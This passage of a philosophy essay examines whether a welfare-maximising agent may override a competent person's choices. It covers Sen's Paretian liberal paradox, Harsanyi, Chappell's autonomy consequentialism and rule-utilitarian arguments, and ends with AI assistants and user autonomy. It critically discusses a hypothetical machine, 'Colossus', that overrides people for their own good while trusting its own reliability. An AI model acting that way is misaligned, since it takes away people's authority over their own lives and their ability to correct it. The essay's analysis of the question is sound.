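The view that the patient has authority over her own life doesn't supply a value for *a*, not even an enormous one such as 1,000. With that value, no operation would be worth forcing on her, but there would be strange effects elsewhere. A maximiser would let 99 people suffer losses of 10 each to prevent another doctor from overruling her. He would also overrule her himself if this stopped two other doctors from overruling their patients, because 2,000 is more than 1,000. People who believe in her authority usually deny that he may do that.

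The number would also have to fall to zero as soon as she consented, even if nothing had changed in her body or prospects, and rise again if she withdrew her consent.

A doctor who accepts a patient's authority over her own treatment can still add up the effects on her welfare to work out what to recommend, and she can do the same to work out what to choose. But the result doesn't permit him to override her decision unless her authority has a threshold and the harm passes it.

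### Two readers and one book

An agent that maximises everybody's satisfied desires has to count what other people want for the patient as well as what she wants. So far the doctor has counted other people only as patients who might lose trust, but her husband, her mother and many of her neighbours may also want her to have the operation. If her wish to decide has a strength of 4, and ten acquaintances each wish with a strength of 1 that she would have the operation, their wishes outweigh hers by 10 to 4.

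In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen proved that even a rule giving each person control over only a small part of her own life can conflict with a principle that almost everyone accepts.

His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about an adulterous affair. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

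Sen's modest rule is that each man should decide whether he himself reads the book, at least when the only alternative is that nobody does. The principle that almost everyone accepts is the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which says that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, it is better. The two conflict as follows:

1. Prude would rather leave the book unread than read it. That is his business, so it is better for nobody to read the book than for Prude to read it.
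2. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread. That is his business, so it is better for Lewd to read the book than for nobody to read it.
3. It follows that it is better for Lewd to read the book than for Prude to read it.
4. But both men would rather that Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle it is better for Prude to read it.

Whatever happens to the book, some other outcome is better. Sen's theorem is that any method of ranking outcomes will produce such contradictions for some set of preferences that people might have, if it follows the Pareto principle and lets at least two people each settle one matter of their own.

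A maximiser who counts every desire has no difficulty choosing, because he simply gives up the rule about liberty. We can see this by giving the men's preferences some invented strengths:

| | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's satisfaction | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Lewd's satisfaction | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 10 |

The maximiser gives the book to Prude, who doesn't want to read it, and keeps it from Lewd, who does. Both men prefer this outcome to Lewd reading the book, but it is hard to call this a society in which people choose what they read.

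Hillinger and Lapham replied that Sen had misunderstood liberalism. They thought it contains no general presumption in favour of a person's choice once that choice affects other people's welfare, as both men's choices do. In a 1971 reply, also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen answered that liberalism would then defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected to what she did. He called this version of liberalism an "empty box", because it would add nothing to the Pareto principle and have no bearing on privacy or the rights of minorities. His answer is convincing, because people rarely need a right to read a book unless someone objects.

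A more promising reply is that the two men could make a deal. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and since both prefer this, a liberal has no obvious reason to stop them. Sen later objected that somebody would have to watch Prude to make sure he was reading, which would not be very liberal. The reply also defends only an agreement that the men actually make, so it doesn't justify an agent that hands Prude the book because he would have agreed to take it.

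Nozick argued instead, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that rights shouldn't be part of a ranking of outcomes. Rights settle some matters first, such as what each man reads, and the ranking applies only to what is left. This avoids the contradiction and fits the view that people have authority over their own lives. But a welfare maximiser ranks every outcome, including those that depend on what people read, so it can't use Nozick's solution without giving up part of its aim.

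*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that freedom from domination, which Pettit defends, has almost the same formal structure as Sen's liberty condition and leads to a version of the same conflict. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who understand the same events differently, as when Prude sees the book as corrupting and Lewd sees it as educational, and rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle.

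### Leaving out malice

A maximiser can also avoid the contradiction by not counting some of the preferences that cause it. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, partly adopted this approach in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", his chapter in Sen and Williams's collection.

Harsanyi thought that moral judgements are the preferences we would have if we were equally likely to turn out to be anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as her circumstances. He argued that a rational person in that position would maximise average welfare. He also thought that what someone wants is the only final test of what is good for her. But he counted only what she would want if she knew the facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state of mind to choose, and he left out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice.

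He leaves them out because utilitarians try to satisfy other people's wishes out of good will towards them, and good will towards one person can't require us to help him hurt another. A sadist still belongs to the moral community, so his wishes for food, company and relief from pain count as much as anyone's, and only his wish to see people suffer is excluded.

Harsanyi is discounting too, but unlike Colossus, he gives a reason. That reason doesn't apply to the patient, because she can decide about her own operation without wanting anyone else to suffer.

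Harsanyi's other correction, which excludes choices that people make rashly or in great excitement, is more dangerous for the patient. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this exclusion makes his theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to freedom. A doctor could use it to claim that his patient is too frightened to choose well, that she truly prefers the operation, and that he is therefore respecting what she wants.

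*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard to prevent. A woman who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or has given in to pressure from her family. To tell whether this preference is really hers, we need a view about what counts as pressure or full information, and her preferences don't contain one. So anyone who corrects her preferences has to rely partly on their own values.

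Correcting them may still sometimes be right. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks informed preferences should prevail over actual ones when people are very ignorant and overriding them has few bad side effects, and he gives water fluoridation as an example. The patient's case is different because she already knows the facts and overriding her could have serious side effects.

Ignoring malicious wishes also fails to solve Sen's problem. Prude may sincerely believe that the book would damage Lewd's character, and Lewd may sincerely want Prude to be less miserable. The patient's relatives love her, so they can still outvote her about her own body if the maximiser ignores only cruel wishes.

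Ng goes further and argues that social decisions should ignore people's concern for others, whether kind or malicious, except for its effect on their own feelings. There is a good argument for this, though it sounds harsh towards kind people. A mother's wish that her daughter be free of pain doesn't make the pain any worse for the daughter, and the maximiser has already counted that pain.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar argument about fairness. Suppose six people want the town to build a theatre and five want a swimming pool. Two others, who would use neither, support the pool because they admire swimmers. If we count all thirteen, the pool wins by seven to six. The theatregoers lose because the swimmers' wishes have in effect been counted more than once, by people who admire them.

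### Counting only wishes about one's own life

Richard Yetter Chappell describes a form of consequentialism (the view that we should bring about the best results) that gives autonomy this kind of priority. An autonomy consequentialist doesn't overrule people for their own good, even if they are being imprudent. She also ignores what busybodies want, so that each person has the final say about what would be good in itself within their own life.

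Chappell gives the example of a young man who wants to leave a traditional religious community. Everyone else there wants him to stay, and many of them love him. An autonomy consequentialist gives their wishes about his life no weight, so on this view it is better in itself for him to leave, however many people disagree. But suppose a magical curse will kill the others painfully if he goes. Their wish to stay alive counts because it is about their own lives, so he may have to give up his plans.

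In Sen's example, this view counts only Prude's wish not to read the book, with a strength of 4, and Lewd's wish to read it, with a strength of 6. Compared with leaving the book unread, giving it to Prude scores −4 and giving it to Lewd scores 6, so Lewd gets the book. The Pareto principle no longer favours giving the book to Prude, because each man's preferences about the other's reading no longer count.

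It isn't always clear whose life a wish is about. The young man's mother may want him to stay because she thinks he should live as his ancestors did, which is plainly a wish about his life. But she may also want to eat with him on Sundays, which is a wish about both their lives. If that wish counts, so might a husband's wish to have a wife who isn't in pain. The autonomy consequentialist could discount a wish to the extent that satisfying it requires controlling what somebody else does with her life. That protects the young man, but it needs an account of what belongs to each person. Feinberg faced much the same problem in drawing the limits of sovereignty.

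Disgust causes a further problem. Suppose 1,000 prudes live in the town, and each loses 0.01 units from disgust at knowing that Lewd is reading the novel. Together they lose 10, and Lewd gains only 6. A hedonist must count all this disgust, so he should take the book away unless he can keep Lewd's reading secret or talk the prudes out of minding. The autonomy consequentialist could treat the disgust as an effect on the prudes' own lives, but then busybodies can get their way by being upset. If she ignores it, she discounts a real feeling because of its source, as the doctor might want to do with his patient's hurt pride.

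She can defend discounting the prudes' disgust while counting the patient's hurt by using the test that separated the patient's pride from the aristocrat's. Everyone could have the control that the patient wants, but the prudes can have the control they want only if Lewd loses his. Someone who thinks that welfare consists only of feelings can't give this reason.

Autonomy consequentialism protects the patient completely from a doctor who is thinking only of her good, but it protects her less from other people's needs. Chappell returns to the man on the footbridge and points out that if we push him in front of the trolley, five people get the future they want instead of one. People often say that respect for autonomy requires us to let the man decide what happens to his body. Chappell asks why it doesn't equally require us to let the five decide what happens to theirs. By the same reasoning,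 if forcing an operation on the patient would save five strangers who wanted to live, we would have to weigh her autonomy against that of all five.

Someone who believes in her authority over her own body will reply that the strangers have authority over their bodies, not hers. Chappell thinks this reply assumes a distinction between harming people and allowing harm to them, and that the value of autonomy can't support that distinction. He seems right that the amount of autonomy in the world can't support it. But people who treat autonomy as a claim never meant to maximise that amount. His argument is therefore more effective against people who infer rights from the value of autonomy than against those who start with rights.

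### Why a maximiser might keep a firm rule

Chappell thinks there is a strong case, based on the results of having such a right, for a right not to be killed or used without permission. He thinks rights to have one's body turn out as one wishes would be much harder to satisfy, because they would make constant demands on everyone else. A maximiser could adopt a rule against overriding competent adults for similar reasons.

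One reason is that the harm from overriding people depends mainly on the policy, not on the single case. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients a year forces an operation on 20 of them. The doctors are right in 90% of these cases, so each operation gains the patient 8 on average, or 6 after subtracting her frustration, for a total of 120. But suppose one in 200 of the hospital's patients hears about the policy and hides a symptom or stays away, losing 3 by it. These 50 people lose 150, so the hospital does more harm than good. The wider harm is 7.5 per operation instead of 1, and the doctors would need to be right more than 97.5% of the time for the policy to do more good than harm.

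A doctor considering his 21st patient may be right that one more forced operation will hardly affect anyone's trust, but if every doctor acted on that reasoning, trust could fall. Harsanyi therefore thought that utilitarians should choose the rule that would have the best results if they all followed it, and then do what it requires. Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because patients who know that a doctor would operate secretly whenever he thought it best won't be reassured by never having heard of him doing so.

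Another reason is that agents misjudge their own reliability. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure he is right in each of 100 cases, but is right in only 60. He expects forced operations to produce an average net gain of 5, but they produce an average loss of 1. An exception for when the doctor is very sure wouldn't help much, because overconfident doctors would use it most.

R. M. Hare's "Ethical theory and utilitarianism", in the same volume as Harsanyi's essay, gives a general account of such rules. Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. A utilitarian with plenty of time and full knowledge of the facts should work out in detail what would be best. But people usually have to act in a hurry, with limited knowledge and a bias towards themselves, so they need fairly simple principles, learned so thoroughly that they are hard to break. They should choose these principles for the good that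 accepting them does. A doctor who feels sick at the thought of operating on someone against her will may do more good over his career than one who calculates each time.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called it rule worship to obey a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. If the doctor thinks he knows this, a maximiser's only reason for him to obey the rule is that he might be wrong, and there is usually a good chance that he is. A doctor who has misjudged his evidence feels just as certain as one who has judged it correctly, so his certainty is a poor guide to whether this case is an exception.

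The rule therefore protects the patient well from ordinary doctors, but less well from an agent that is almost never wrong and whose exceptions nobody could discover or predict, because such an agent would have no reason of this kind to keep the rule. Colossus presumably thinks it is such an agent. A machine that was merely overconfident would think the same of itself, and people living under either machine would find it hard to tell which they had.

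### AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants have to decide how far an assistant should serve a user's long-term good when it differs from what she asks for. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, but distinguishes guidance a user has consented to from guidance that experts impose on her. It holds that a user may authorise an assistant to keep her to her own deeper goals, but that nobody else should choose those goals for her. The paper compares the assistant to a lawyer or doctor whose client keeps the final choice.

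The companies' published guidelines tend toward the same view. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Model Spec, the company's framework for how its models should behave, is meant to define how they should respect user freedom, among other things. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, says that models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them, and should offer criticism where appropriate. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and also care about their long-term well-being.

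Users may also hand their decisions over to an AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem was potential for distorted beliefs, which was rated severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems.

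In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. But approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. Immediate approval is therefore a poor measure of welfare even on the desire view, if that view counts what people want after reflection. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer, and a user who knowingly delegates a decision hasn't necessarily lost autonomy.
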